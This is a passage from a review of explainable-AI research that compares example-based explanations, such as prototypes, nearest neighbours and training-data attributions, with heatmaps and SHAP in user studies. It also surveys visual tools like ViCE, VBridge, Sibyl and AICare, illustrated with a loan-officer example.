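N is a training image, P is the prototype, each M is a mask that blanks out everything except one important region, and ρ is a constant. The user sees the three images with the lowest L.

The case affects this formula's choice of images only through the class the model predicted for it, so the three images are better described as typical members of that class than as neighbours of the case. Ford and Keane's measurements fit this reading, because the chosen images were further from the case and closer to the prototype than ordinary nearest neighbours were.

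Typical examples may help people spot a model's errors better than nearest neighbours do. Ford and Keane showed 98 people handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script they were unlikely to know. The model had misread half of the 36 digits. The nearest neighbours of a misread digit tend to be odd-looking members of the wrong class that resemble it, so the mistake looks reasonable. Typical examples of that class make the mismatch easier to see. People who saw typical examples judged 70% of the predictions correctly, compared with 65% for people who saw nearest neighbours, and took 12.9 seconds per digit instead of 15.7. They were also more doubtful about the model's errors and just as confident about its correct answers. However, every participant saw examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether either kind is better than none.

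Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, go the other way and compute attributions for the training images. Their method finds the parts of the training images that most influenced the prediction for a new image. It starts by scoring every training image:

$$S=\cos\bigl(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\text{new}),\ \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\text{train})\bigr)$$

Each ∇ lists how the model's error on one image would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. A high score S means that training on the training image also reduces the error on the new image, and a negative score means that it increases that error. The method then calculates how much each pixel of the training image affects S and displays the result as a heatmap.

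To test the heatmaps, Bacha and George kept only the most influential 20% of the pixels in a training image and trained the model on it for one more step. The model's error on the new image fell by 0.08 on average. When they kept a random 20% instead, the error rose by 0.08.

Bacha and George also trained a model to distinguish sheep from cows, with a red square in the corner of every training picture of a sheep. The model learned to rely on the square and often classified sheep without one as cows. An ordinary heatmap of such a mistake mostly highlighted the sheep. No attribution restricted to that picture could have shown the cause, because the square wasn't in it. The new method highlighted the square in the training images. But its score uses the correct label of the new image, which a developer investigating a known error has and a loan officer doesn't. Bacha and George didn't test whether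 the heatmaps help people.

### Heatmaps against neighbours

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared heatmaps with similar training images as explanations. They showed 320 people without special training a photograph, a network's label for it and the network's confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a heatmap. Others saw the three training images from the predicted class that were closest to the photograph in the network's embedding. About half of the participants judged everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, and the rest judged dog breeds.

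| Shown besides the label and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Heatmap (GradCAM) | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heatmap (Extremal Perturbation) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap that ignores the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the neighbours helped more than any heatmap, although the lead over Extremal Perturbation wasn't statistically significant. In one example, the network called a bird a lorikeet. The neighbours all had a blue and orange pattern that the bird lacked, so people could see the mistake. A heatmap would only have highlighted the bird. All participants had seen three random examples of the predicted class before each question, so close neighbours apparently helped more than random examples.

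On the dog pictures, seeing the neighbours made people significantly less accurate. The network mislabelled two-thirds of these pictures, and half of those errors came from tiny changes the researchers had made to fool it. For the altered pictures, the neighbours often showed a breed almost identical to the right one, and people accepted the wrong label. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered pictures and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice, people with neighbours got 82.9% right. This beat every other group, as well as the 81.1% the network achieved alone by rejecting its low-confidence labels. Neighbours may therefore help in ordinary use but make people more likely to accept wrong labels when pictures have been altered to fool the network.

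Eleven machine learning researchers also did the ImageNet task. The six who saw neighbours averaged 76.7% and the five who saw GradCAM heatmaps averaged 68.0%, but these groups are too small to support firm conclusions.

Participants in this experiment weren't told how the network had labelled the neighbours, so they could compare the pictures but couldn't check whether the network had been right on similar cases. They also saw neighbours only from the predicted class. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed people neighbours from several probable classes. People relied on wrong predictions less often and decided more accurately than with neighbours from the top class alone.

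Given results like these, attributions might add nothing to what users learn from looking at examples. A heatmap can only show which parts of one input influenced the model. Someone who looked through many test cases and noted which features went with which predictions could learn the same thing, and also see how often the model was wrong.

The evidence doesn't support going that far. *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) found that heatmaps and examples each helped people catch a network's errors, and that heatmaps helped more. People shown both gained less than the sum of the two separate gains. The argument also fits developers, who have time to study hundreds of cases, better than it fits someone with one decision to make. Looking at 20 similar borrowers wouldn't reveal the clerical error in this applicant's payment record, but the +8 for late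 payments might lead the officer to it.

### Predicting what the model will do

Neighbours might also help people anticipate a model's mistakes. In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked 149 crowd workers to predict whether a classifier would label a picture as being about baseball. After a first round of 20 pictures, about half the participants also saw each picture's four nearest neighbours in a simplified map of the classifier's embedding. Everyone learned the classifier's answer after each prediction.

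In the last round, people who were shown neighbours correctly predicted an average of 14.3 of the classifier's 20 answers, clearly more than the 12.8 for people who weren't. But the classifier classified 14 of the 20 pictures correctly, so someone who always predicted the correct class would have scored about as well as the people shown neighbours. Participants did best when most of the neighbours belonged to the class the classifier chose.

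Seeing the neighbours also made participants worse at judging for themselves whether a picture was about baseball. Those who saw no neighbours were right about 98% of the time. Among the others, accuracy fell from 98.9% in the first round to 92.4% and 93.4% once the neighbours appeared. On one picture, only 56% of them were right, compared with 99% of those without neighbours. A doctor whose reading of a scan shifts towards the model's would be less likely to catch the model's mistakes.

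The researchers chose pictures whose neighbours often belonged to the other class, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use. Having people write down their own judgment first may also help. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiments, this removed the harm caused by showing people the model's formula, though nobody tried it in the baseball study.

### When people see the model's errors on neighbours

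Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, come closest to testing the local fit criterion with people. Half of their 26 participants judged from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the other half guessed people's professions from short biographies. Each person judged 16 cases, first alone and then with a model's prediction. The second time, they also saw a LIME explanation for eight of the cases and the two nearest training cases for the other eight, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each training case.

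| | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Model alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Person with prediction and LIME | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Person with prediction and neighbours | 71.1% | 71.2% |

With neighbours, people did better than either they or the model did alone, which is rare in this field. Copying the neighbours' true answers would not have achieved this, since it would have given 63% accuracy on income and 60% on professions. With LIME, people followed the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

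The published counts show where the gain came from. The following table adds them up across both tasks and groups the decisions by whether the model had been right about the two neighbours.

| Model's record on the two neighbours | Decisions where the model was right | Decisions where it was wrong | Of those where it was wrong, answered correctly by the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right about both | 93 | 33 | 9 |
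| Right about one | 37 | 22 | 5 |
| Wrong about both | 0 | 23 | 20 |

Whenever the model had been wrong about both neighbours, it was also wrong about the present case, and people nearly always noticed. This is what the local fit criterion predicts, and it shows that people can act on such information without training in statistics. But the model had been wrong about both neighbours for only 23 of its 78 wrong predictions. With the other 55, people were right only about a quarter of the time, and seeing one error out of two neighbours did little to help them. Different people also judged some of the same cases, so the perfect record in the bottom row may rest on just a few cases.

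Chen and colleagues asked participants to think aloud and identified three ways they came to override the model. Some had a strong opinion about the answer, like the participant who knew that truck drivers can earn a lot. Some disagreed with how the explanation treated a feature. Others saw signs that the model was unreliable, and this was much clearer from the neighbours than from LIME. People also learned from the neighbours. One participant first guessed that a biography was a psychologist's, then noticed that it shared an organisation with one of the neighbours and switched to teacher. Some participants who saw LIME's highlights just skimmed the coloured words.

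Neighbours did worse in one situation, when the model was right and the person had at first been wrong. More people then changed their minds after seeing LIME (72% against 58% in the profession task). Neighbours are therefore less attractive if the model is much more accurate than the person. In this experiment, the model was wrong six times out of 16.

The sample was small, most participants had experience with machine learning, and thinking aloud probably made them pay more attention than usual. No participant saw the prediction without an explanation, so some of the gain over working alone may come from the prediction itself. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley used the income results as a reference when testing whether 14 AI models could stand in for human participants. Across five varied experiments, the AI models' rankings of explanations tended to agree with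 people's. This is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't replace a larger experiment with people.

### Sonographers

Showing professionals similar cases can also fail to help them. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. Each assessed 65 images in three stages, first unaided, then with a model's estimate, and then with the estimate plus an explanation. The explanation showed parts of training images that the model had matched to parts of the image being assessed, with heatmaps marking the regions. It was meant to help a clinician recognise that the image looked like, for example, a 30-week fetus from the training data.

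The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when the explanation was added. The improvement from the explanation could easily be chance, and the model alone had an error of only 9.4 days. With explanations, one clinician's error fell by 7.1 days, while another's rose by 4.6, and four of the ten clinicians did worse. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI didn't predict who would benefit. People who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, so their opinions were a better guide in this study than usual.

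Several comments suggest that the model's measure of similarity didn't match the clinicians' own. One participant couldn't understand why some explanations showed fetuses of a completely different age. Another found that the matched regions often had nothing to do with the image. Sonographers normally measure the head and look up the result on a growth chart, so matching small patches of an image was unfamiliar to them.

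Like the ImageNet neighbours, these explanations also showed images that were similar by the model's measure but left out how well the model had done on them. The disappointing result therefore counts against this way of presenting similar cases, but the study didn't test the kind of record the loan officer would use.

### The case against similar cases

*Position* (Dodge, 2022) argues that developers should generally avoid explaining predictions with similar cases. One reason is that most models don't work by comparing cases, so a list of neighbours misrepresents how the model reached its prediction. This is a good objection to telling a refused applicant "we refused you because these 20 people defaulted", but it doesn't apply when an officer wants to know how accurate the model has been, because a record of past errors doesn't have to reflect how the model works.

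Dodge also objects that such explanations can contradict the predictions they are meant to justify. In an earlier study of a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend, Dodge and others found that for 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of the people with identical features had the predicted label. "We predict that you will reoffend, though most people like you didn't" is absurd as a justification, but a judge deciding whether to believe the prediction should know it. Chen and colleagues' participants benefited most when the neighbours contradicted the model.

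People also seem to dislike these explanations. In two studies that Dodge cites, participants considered them the least fair of four kinds. One participant complained that the system had compared a defendant with only 22 identical people, of whom barely more than half reoffended. The complaint was reasonable. If 12 of the 22 reoffended, the Wilson interval is 35% to 73%, which is weak evidence for any decision. Showing the interval would make this obvious. Dodge also cites a more worrying experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, in which examples led people to follow wrong advice and didn't improve their performance.

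Two applicants with predicted risks of 29 and 31 are very similar, yet the bank lends to one and refuses the other. A list of past decisions is therefore misleading near the limit. This matters less for a comparison of default rates, because both applicants have about the same chance of defaulting. Missing features are a harder problem, because borrowers who look the same on paper may differ in their savings or health. The observed 75% is still a reasonable estimate for people with the same record, but the officer may know something that makes this applicant different from them.

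Even with complete data, users may not see why the model treats two cases as similar, as happened with the sonographers. *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (2023) proposes training the embedding on people's judgments of similarity as well as on the correct labels. In its experiments, the resulting neighbours looked more alike to people and supported better decisions, and the model was no less accurate. This is promising for images, but it may work less well where the model is useful because it picks up similarities that people can't see.

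Finally, neighbours are real people, so showing their cases can reveal private information. Dodge gives the example of an insurer that explains its decision by describing a previous customer's age, driving history and accident. Removing the name may not be enough, because a combination of birth date, sex and location can identify someone. The officer may have permission to open past borrowers' files, but a refused applicant doesn't, so the bank could give the applicant only the count of 15 defaults out of 20. Even a count can reveal private information. If all 20 had defaulted, anyone who knew that a colleague was among them would know that the colleague had defaulted.

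## Which visual tools set one prediction among other cases?

A list of 20 similar borrowers with ten features each gives a loan officer 200 numbers, too many to compare when making a quick decision. Researchers have built visual tools that show other cases beside the prediction as charts, ranges or a few selected examples. Few of these researchers have tested whether people make better decisions with the tools.

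### Choosing other cases and condensing them

Yuan and Bertini reviewed 20 papers on understanding or debugging models with examples and derived a taxonomy of the choices involved. They define the context of a case as a set of other cases that someone selects or generates to understand how the model made its prediction.

A designer makes three choices about which cases to show with a prediction. The first is whether to measure similarity from the data (such as the colours in two photographs) or from the model (such as the values in a network's last layer). The second is which predictions those cases can have. Counterfactual examples have a different prediction from the present case, while nearest neighbours can have any prediction. The third is whether to use existing cases or artificial ones.

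The tool then has to summarise the context. It can show single cases, distributions such as a histogram of the neighbours' debts, or a software-generated sentence. For such a sentence, Yuan and Bertini give the example that a diabetes model predicts good health for people under 30 with a body mass index under 35.

The taxonomy is convenient for comparing tools, but it has no category for whether the model was right about the other cases. "Model output" covers only predictions, so a designer could make every choice in the taxonomy and still leave out the actual outcomes. The officer needed those outcomes to learn that 15 of 20 similar borrowers had defaulted, when the model's predictions implied about eight defaults.

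### Distributions and counterfactual examples

*ViCE* (Gomez, Holter, Yuan and Bertini, 2020) is a visual tool for people, such as loan officers and doctors, who have to explain or question a single prediction. Each feature has a column that marks the person's value and is shaded darker where more cases lie. Users can limit the shading to people with known good or known bad outcomes, so a loan officer could see whether an applicant's debt is more typical of borrowers who paid on time or of those who fell behind.

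Arrows in the columns show a counterfactual example. To find it, ViCE divides each feature into ten bins and tries moving each value up or down by one bin. It keeps the move that shifts the prediction furthest towards the other class, then repeats this until the predicted class changes. By default, it stops without finding one if it would have to change more than five features or move any feature by more than five bins.

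In the loan example, suppose one step changes debt by ten percentage points, late payments by one, or time in the job by two years. Starting from a risk of 42, one step lowers the risk to 37 if debt falls, 38 if there is one fewer late payment, and 40 if time in the job increases. The search picks debt because it lowers the risk most, and three such steps bring the risk to 27, below the bank's limit of 30. The officer would see an arrow from a debt of 60 to a debt of 30.

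Users can also lock a feature they consider impossible to change. With debt locked, the search removes the late payments one by one and stops when none remain, at a risk of exactly 30. For the officer who discovers the clerical error, this result is more reliable than subtracting a SHAP value, because the software runs the model on the changed record.

However, the search can miss solutions. If a model lowers the risk only when two features improve together, changing either one alone doesn't change the prediction, so the search has no basis for choosing the next step. It can also produce a combination of values that no applicant could have, because it changes features separately. The shading treats each feature separately too, so, like percentiles, it can't reveal an unusual combination of ordinary values.

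Users might also mistake the arrows for real-world advice. In one diabetes example, the model wrongly classifies a patient as at risk, and the arrows point to slightly higher blood pressure and thicker skin. Gomez and colleagues present this as information that benefits the user, but a patient who raised their blood pressure would change the prediction without becoming healthier.

Gomez and colleagues demonstrate ViCE on real applications for home equity credit, which the credit-scoring company FICO released for a competition. The model predicts whether a homeowner will ever fall at least 90 days behind on payments. For one applicant, it gave a 29% probability of a good record. ViCE suggested many more accounts in good standing, a longer time since the last late payment, and a slightly higher number of recent credit inquiries. The last suggestion is strange, since lenders usually consider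 many inquiries a bad sign.

Gomez and colleagues locked the features that depend on time passing, since an applicant in a hurry can't wait for them to change. ViCE then found no change within its limits that would reverse the decision. A loan officer would then know there is little point in telling this applicant to fix one or two things and reapply next month. But the researchers only demonstrated ViCE on an applicant they picked arbitrarily, and no loan officer or applicant tried it.

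#### Tracing one error in Context Sight

Yuan and Bertini's own tool, Context Sight, uses the same credit data and offers more ways to summarise the context. It is meant for debugging models, so the user starts with a prediction known to be wrong. In the example, the model is a neural network with 72.67% accuracy, and the user selects an applicant it wrongly predicted would default.

Context Sight retrieves neighbours from the training data with a distance that can handle both numbers and categories:

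$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_j \delta_j^2}$$

For a numerical feature, δ is the difference between the two cases divided by the feature's range. For a categorical feature, δ is 0 if the cases match and 1 if they don't. If debts range from 0 to 100, a difference of 20 gives δ = 0.2, while a different type of job gives δ = 1. A mismatch in one category therefore counts as much as the largest possible difference in debt, which may not be what a user means by "similar".

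A separate program, DiCE, generates counterfactual examples. The user can then view all these cases in a table, as lines across parallel axes, or feature by feature.

The wrongly classified applicant had a balance on 80% of their credit accounts ("trades" in credit reports). One axis compares this value with the counterfactual example's, and from this comparison Yuan and Bertini thought the model might have learned too low a threshold for applicants who won't default. Two more axes separate the context examples by class. Around 80%, there were more default cases and fewer non-default cases, which they think may have caused the error.

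These two diagnoses are hard to reconcile. If most similar borrowers with balances on 80% of their accounts defaulted, the threshold is reasonable and this applicant was an exception. Raising the threshold would correct this prediction but might make several others wrong. A developer would have to check the model's errors on many applicants near 80% before changing anything.

Context Sight also writes a summary that tells users which feature ranges to check. It chooses them by the entropy of the predictions in a subgroup. If the model predicts default for a share p of the subgroup, the entropy is

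$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy of the predictions is 1 when they are evenly split, 0.47 when nine out of ten are the same, and 0 when they are all the same. Low entropy shows where the model is consistent, but the model can be consistently wrong. If it predicts default for everyone in a subgroup and half of them repay, the entropy is still 0. A summary based on the error rate would be closer to the local fit criterion.

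Yuan and Bertini hadn't tested Context Sight with users when they presented it. They planned to observe practitioners working with it and wrote that nobody yet knew how practitioners use context to debug a model.

### Letting clinicians choose the comparison group

For *VBridge*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with six clinicians at a children's hospital in China, who averaged 17 years of experience. The models predict complications after heart surgery, using the records of 1,826 children, a quarter of whom had complications. Many of the features are statistics that clinicians don't normally use, such as the trend of a child's pulse during the operation. A SHAP bar for such a feature is hard to interpret if the clinician doesn't know whether the value is high or low, and no textbook gives a normal range.

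VBridge compares a patient's values with ranges calculated from the hospital's own patients. The clinician selects a comparison group, such as infants between 28 days and 12 months old, and the software uses those who had no complications. Arrows mark the patient's values that are above or below the group's range. The clinician can then check what the model would predict if an abnormal value were just inside the range.

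The range itself needs a closer look. Cheng and colleagues describe it as the 95% confidence interval of the healthy group's mean, which is

$$\bar x\pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

where s is the standard deviation and n is the number of children. This interval describes how precisely the hospital knows the average. It doesn't describe how much healthy children vary. In one example, the group had 550 children without complications, so the interval would extend only 0.08 standard deviations to either side of the mean. If the values followed a bell curve, about 93% of these healthy children would be outside it. A range that contains 95% of them would have to be 23 times as wide. Clinicians who tried VBridge saw plenty of measurements within the range, so the software may use a wider one than the description implies. A hospital that copied the formula would mark almost every patient as abnormal.

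It may also confuse clinicians that the arrow beside a feature depends on the group they selected, while the SHAP bar depends on SHAP's reference data. If the group and the reference data differ, a value that is normal for infants can still have a long bar, because infants differ from the other children.

VBridge also connects each attribution to the patient's original records. A curve leads from the pulse features to a chart of the pulse during surgery, where the software can highlight the minutes that influenced a feature most. To find them, it replaces each short stretch of the chart in turn with a straight line and measures how much the feature changes.

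These links can expose errors in the data. During development, the researchers traced what looked like a cardiac arrest to a faulty sensor, much as the loan officer traced three late payments to a clerical error.

One clinician used the tool to examine a two-month-old at high predicted risk. He saw that the mean lactate level (a sign of poor oxygen supply) was unusually high, and opened the chart to find out when it had risen. He first suspected the heart-lung machine, which had started at about 3 p.m., but lactate was already high by 3:11, too soon for the machine to have caused it. He then noticed a sudden drop in the pulse at around 2:30 and concluded that an emergency at that time was the likely cause. The SHAP bar drew his attention to lactate, but he needed the charts and the normal range to work out the likely cause of the rise.

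#### A fixed sample of patients

*Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (Sheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that interfaces commonly compare a patient with a group. It drew 12 recurring designs from 43 papers, published from 2015 to 2024, that described and justified an interface for health professionals. "Patient vs Cohort" overlays one patient's data on a group's statistics. For example, one tool marks a patient's predicted risk of dropping out of treatment on a histogram of other patients' risks, because clinicians couldn't tell whether the number was high. "Interactive Cohort Selection" lets the user choose who is in the group.

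Four of the 12 health professionals Sheng and colleagues interviewed warned that a badly chosen comparison group can introduce bias. As in the loan example, the same person can look alarming beside one group and average beside another. A loan officer who changes the group until the applicant looks the way the officer expects will learn little from the comparison.

A newer tool, AICare, avoids this by choosing the group itself. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the tool in three hospital departments. AICare predicts dialysis patients' risk of death and the risk of preterm birth in multiple pregnancies. It charts the patient's risk over successive visits, lists each feature's importance, and adds a short text written by a large language model. A separate view shows how a feature's value relates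 to its importance and to the predicted risk across a random sample of 100 cases.

Random sampling prevents anyone from picking a convenient comparison group, but it is a poor way to learn about unusual patients. If one patient in a hundred resembles the present one, there is a 37% chance that the sample includes no similar patient. The view also shows predicted risks rather than outcomes, so users can see that a patient is unusual but not whether the model has been right about such patients.

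Another design in Sheng and colleagues' collection applies the density criterion in a chart of the model. A curve shows how the prediction changes with one feature, and bars below it show how many training cases have each value. An oncologist they interviewed said the bars would indicate areas "where I might have less trust". At Bank B, such a chart would show the predicted risk still rising at a debt of 60, where the bars show almost no training cases. Two nephrologists thought some users might not know enough about AI to relate the curve to the bars.

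### Context that screeners didn't want

In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) designed a tool for child-welfare screeners in a Colorado county, who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A team spends five to ten minutes on a case, with only the last minute or two for discussion. The model uses 461 features to predict whether authorities will remove the child from the home within two years, and gives the risk as a score from 1 to 20.

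Sibyl's default view shows SHAP values as bars, labelled "risk factors" and "protective factors" because screeners use those words. In the Factor Distributions view, the user picks a score and sees what percentage of past children with that score were removed from their homes, and how each feature was distributed among them.

This comes close to the check the loan officer needed, since it compares predictions with what happened. But it treats two children as similar if they have the same score, even if one scores 15 because of a parent's criminal record and the other because of earlier referrals. If the model overestimated the risk for children like the first and underestimated it for children like the second, the errors could cancel out in the average. The authorities also decide which children to remove, so a high percentage may partly reflect how they usually act and not only how much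 danger the children were in.

The screeners thought this view showed too much to use while making a decision. They could imagine using it in training or to find gaps in the services offered to families.

They objected more strongly to another view, which showed the histories of similar past cases on a common timeline, with every referral, investigation and removal. Their profession discourages basing decisions on past cases that merely seem similar, because this can lead to bias and self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, screeners who see that similar children were removed may be quicker to investigate. This can lead to more removals, which make the next case look riskier. Zytek and colleagues therefore left this view out of their formal study. County officials suggested using it afterwards to review unusual predictions.

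In the study, 13 screeners and 12 data or social scientists judged case descriptions with the remaining views and marked which ones had helped.

| View | Helpful to screeners | Helpful to the others |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP bars for this case | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Past cases with the same score | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Predictions for changed features | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Overall importance of each feature | 0% | 0% |

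The percentages are shares of 73 case analyses by screeners and 75 by the others. People who do this work clearly preferred attributions to context. The layout may explain part of this preference, since the SHAP bars were on the first page and users had to look for the rest. Zytek and colleagues suggest two other reasons. The screeners had little time, and some context may be more useful to people who learn it before they start on a case.

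The study didn't measure decision quality. It used synthetic data for privacy reasons, so there were no real outcomes to compare the decisions with. The preferred view also caused some confusion. One screener saw a large bar that marked two parents' missing birth dates as protective, and couldn't imagine how missing dates would protect a child.

#### Showing less, or showing it later

Two of the designs that Sheng and colleagues collected address the same shortage of time and attention. "Hiding Explanations by Default" hides the explanation until the user asks for it, typically after disagreeing with the model. This saves time, but if the clinician and the model make the same mistake, they agree, and the clinician is unlikely to open the explanation.

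"Delayed Prediction" makes users enter their own judgment before they see the model's. Nine of the 12 health professionals said this might be especially useful for novices. Three pointed out that some warnings, such as one for sepsis, should appear immediately. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiments give "Delayed Prediction" some support.

Sheng and colleagues tested their collection in a workshop with 14 interface designers, who sketched screens for medical tools and found the designs helpful. So the collection is good evidence of what designers do and why, but it doesn't show which designs improve a diagnosis.

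### Talking oneself into a wrong prediction

*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh and colleagues, 2021) provides the most informative comparison of context with attributions. Suresh and colleagues trained a network to sort single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram into normal beats and three kinds of abnormal ones. Their tool finds the 50 training beats closest to the beat being classified in the network's embedding. A bar chart counts how many belong to each class, and a row of 50 coloured dots arranges them from most to least similar. When the user selects some of the dots, the tool draws those beats on top of each other, and the more closely the lines overlap, the more consistent the neighbours are.

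Eleven physicians and three medical students spent half an hour with this display and half an hour with one based on LIME, which highlighted the important parts of the beat and gave the predicted class with its probability. Suresh and colleagues collected comments and recorded how often people agreed with the model. For each display, they chose 12 beats, four of which had wrong predictions. Finally, everyone used a version of the neighbour display with an editor that could stretch, compress, amplify or dampen the beat.

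| Agreement with the prediction | LIME | Neighbours | Neighbours and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it was right | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| When it was wrong | 73% | 48% | 50% |

With LIME, people agreed with wrong predictions more often than with right ones. Seven of the 14 at first leaned towards the correct class and then persuaded themselves otherwise. One first said that a beat didn't look normal, but after seeing that the model had classified it as normal, she found a few normal features in it and changed her answer.

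When participants saw neighbours, agreement moved in the right direction in both rows, whereas in most of the experiments on attributions people tended to accept more of everything or less of everything. The neighbours also gave participants something specific to check. In one case, most neighbours were normal beats, but a participant noticed that these had a P-wave (a small bump before the main spike) and the present beat didn't. The abnormal neighbours also lacked a P-wave, so the participant correctly chose the abnormal class.

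The comparison is confounded because each display had its own 12 beats, so the wrong predictions with LIME may have been harder to spot. The prediction was also the network's most probable class with LIME but the majority class among the neighbours in the other display. Participants who didn't agree with a prediction often wanted more information and didn't name another class, so lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean more correct diagnoses. Thinking aloud probably made all participants more careful. A third of the predictions were wrong, compared with fewer than 2% in the network's ordinary test, so the study shows how people treat errors but not how they would perform in everyday use.

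The editor didn't reduce agreement with wrong predictions any further. Ten participants used it to test ideas, for example that stretching a narrow beat would make the model call it normal. The students often couldn't think of anything to test.

#### Fifty neighbours, however far away

The display always shows 50 neighbours, even if none of them is close. Suresh and colleagues considered placing the dots according to their distance from the current beat, but decided against it because distances in an embedding mean nothing to a physician and the dots would overlap. The user therefore sees the order of the neighbours but not how similar they are.

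This caused trouble with rare beats. One abnormal class made up only 2.7% of the training data, and the network classified 70.5% of its test cases correctly, against 99.6% for normal beats. The neighbours of a beat in this class sometimes looked quite unlike it. Participants couldn't work out why the model treated them as similar, and didn't realise that the training data might contain too few good matches until the researchers explained this afterwards.

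A line of text about density, such as "Only 2.7% of the training beats belong to this class", might have been enough. But the class of a new beat is uncertain, so a warning based on the beat's distance to its neighbours would be more reliable. The physicians wouldn't need to see the distance itself.

#### Learning from the model or giving in to it

Context doesn't necessarily stop people from talking themselves into agreeing with a model. In the other VBridge case study, an experienced physician examined an 11-month-old and thought complications were unlikely, but the model predicted a high risk of lung complications. Among the features with the largest SHAP values, she found two blood measurements above the reference range. One was carboxyhaemoglobin, which doctors use to detect carbon monoxide poisoning and she had never used to predict complications. The other can be a sign of anaemia,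 which might make a child more vulnerable to infection. She then agreed with the model.

She may have learned something that surgeons usually overlook, as Cheng and colleagues suggest, or she may have found reasons to believe a prediction she had been right to doubt, as half of the participants did with LIME. Readers can't tell which, because the case description doesn't include whether the child developed complications. With dozens of measurements on the screen, and a range that may be too narrow, almost any patient will have a few abnormal values that support a prediction. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that starting from a prediction and looking for evidence can lead to confirmation bias, and that they haven't measured whether their design reduces it.

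### What the researchers tested

| Tool | Comparison cases | Summary on the screen | People who tried it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViCE (Gomez and colleagues) | All cases and a generated counterfactual | Distributions and arrows | None | Worked example |
| Context Sight (Yuan and Bertini) | Neighbours by feature values, generated counterfactuals | Single cases, distributions and text | None | Worked example |
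| VBridge (Cheng and colleagues) | Patients the clinician selects | Ranges and distributions | 4 clinicians | Case studies and interviews |
| Sibyl (Zytek and colleagues) | Past cases with the same score | Distributions and removal rates | 13 screeners, 12 others | Ratings of helpfulness and trust |
| Heartbeat display (Suresh and colleagues) | Neighbours in the embedding | Single beats and a bar chart | 11 physicians, 3 students | Agreement with right and wrong predictions |
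| AICare (Zhu and colleagues) | Random sample of 100 | Scatter plots | 16 clinicians | Errors, time, workload and confidence |

The four clinicians who evaluated VBridge had also helped design it, so their praise is weak evidence. Their case studies still show in detail how a clinician might combine attributions with records. Only the heartbeat and AICare studies compared what people did with and without a particular display on cases where the researchers knew the right answers. Neither study gave people the same attributions with and without context, so neither shows what the context adds.

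The AICare study came closest to measuring real decisions. Each clinician assessed the risk of five real patients using AICare and of five others using a static summary of their records. The researchers deliberately included patients about whom the model was wrong. With AICare, clinicians reported a significantly lower mental workload and more confidence in their assessments, but their accuracy was about the same.

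More confidence with the same accuracy isn't an improvement in itself, and it could make a clinician slower to order another test. The lower workload helps people who have many patients to review, but it may have little to do with the model or the 100 comparison cases, because AICare also turned each patient's history into interactive charts, which the static summary didn't. A control group with the charts but no predictions would have separated these effects.

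Senior clinicians explored the data more actively than junior clinicians, challenged the model's reasoning, and spent slightly longer on their cases. Junior clinicians, who had less medical knowledge to check the model against, interacted with the display less and used it mainly to organise their own analysis.

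## Which visual tools summarise the model's behaviour over many cases?

A loan officer who reads explanations one at a time soon forms a general idea of how the model works. After seeing long bars for late payments in a few applicants' explanations, the officer may conclude that late payments always weigh heavily. Developers do much the same when they look through a handful of predictions before releasing a model.

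*EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) measured how wrong such conclusions can be, using a classifier that decides whether a film review is positive. In one review, SHAP gave "memorable" an attribution of 0.48 and "for" an attribution of −0.02. A reader might conclude from these values that strongly positive words raise the score a lot and that stop words (common words such as "for" and "the") hardly matter.

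To test such an inference, Zhou and colleagues write it as a rule with two parts: a set A of words and a range B that should contain their attributions. If u is a random word and e(u) is its attribution, three numbers describe the rule:

$$\text{coverage}=P(u\in A)\qquad \text{validity}=P(e(u)\in B\mid u\in A)\qquad \text{sharpness}=1-P(e(u)\in B)$$

Coverage is the share of words the rule applies to, and validity is how often it's right about those words. Sharpness is low if the range is so wide that almost any word would fit it.

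The rule from the review would be that words more positive than "memorable" have attributions between 0.48 and 1. It applies to 1.6% of all words and is right for only 3.1% of those. For the rule to be right 90% of the time, the range has to widen to between −0.01 and 1. But 71% of all words, positive or not, fall in that range, so readers would learn very little about positive words from it. Only 64% of stop words have attributions between −0.05 and 0.05.

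In the loan model, an officer can generalise from one case because each point of debt adds half a point of risk for everybody. An officer who sees +10 for a debt of 60 can safely conclude that larger debts add more than 10. Generalising from one case is less safe with text, because the effect of a word depends on the words around it.

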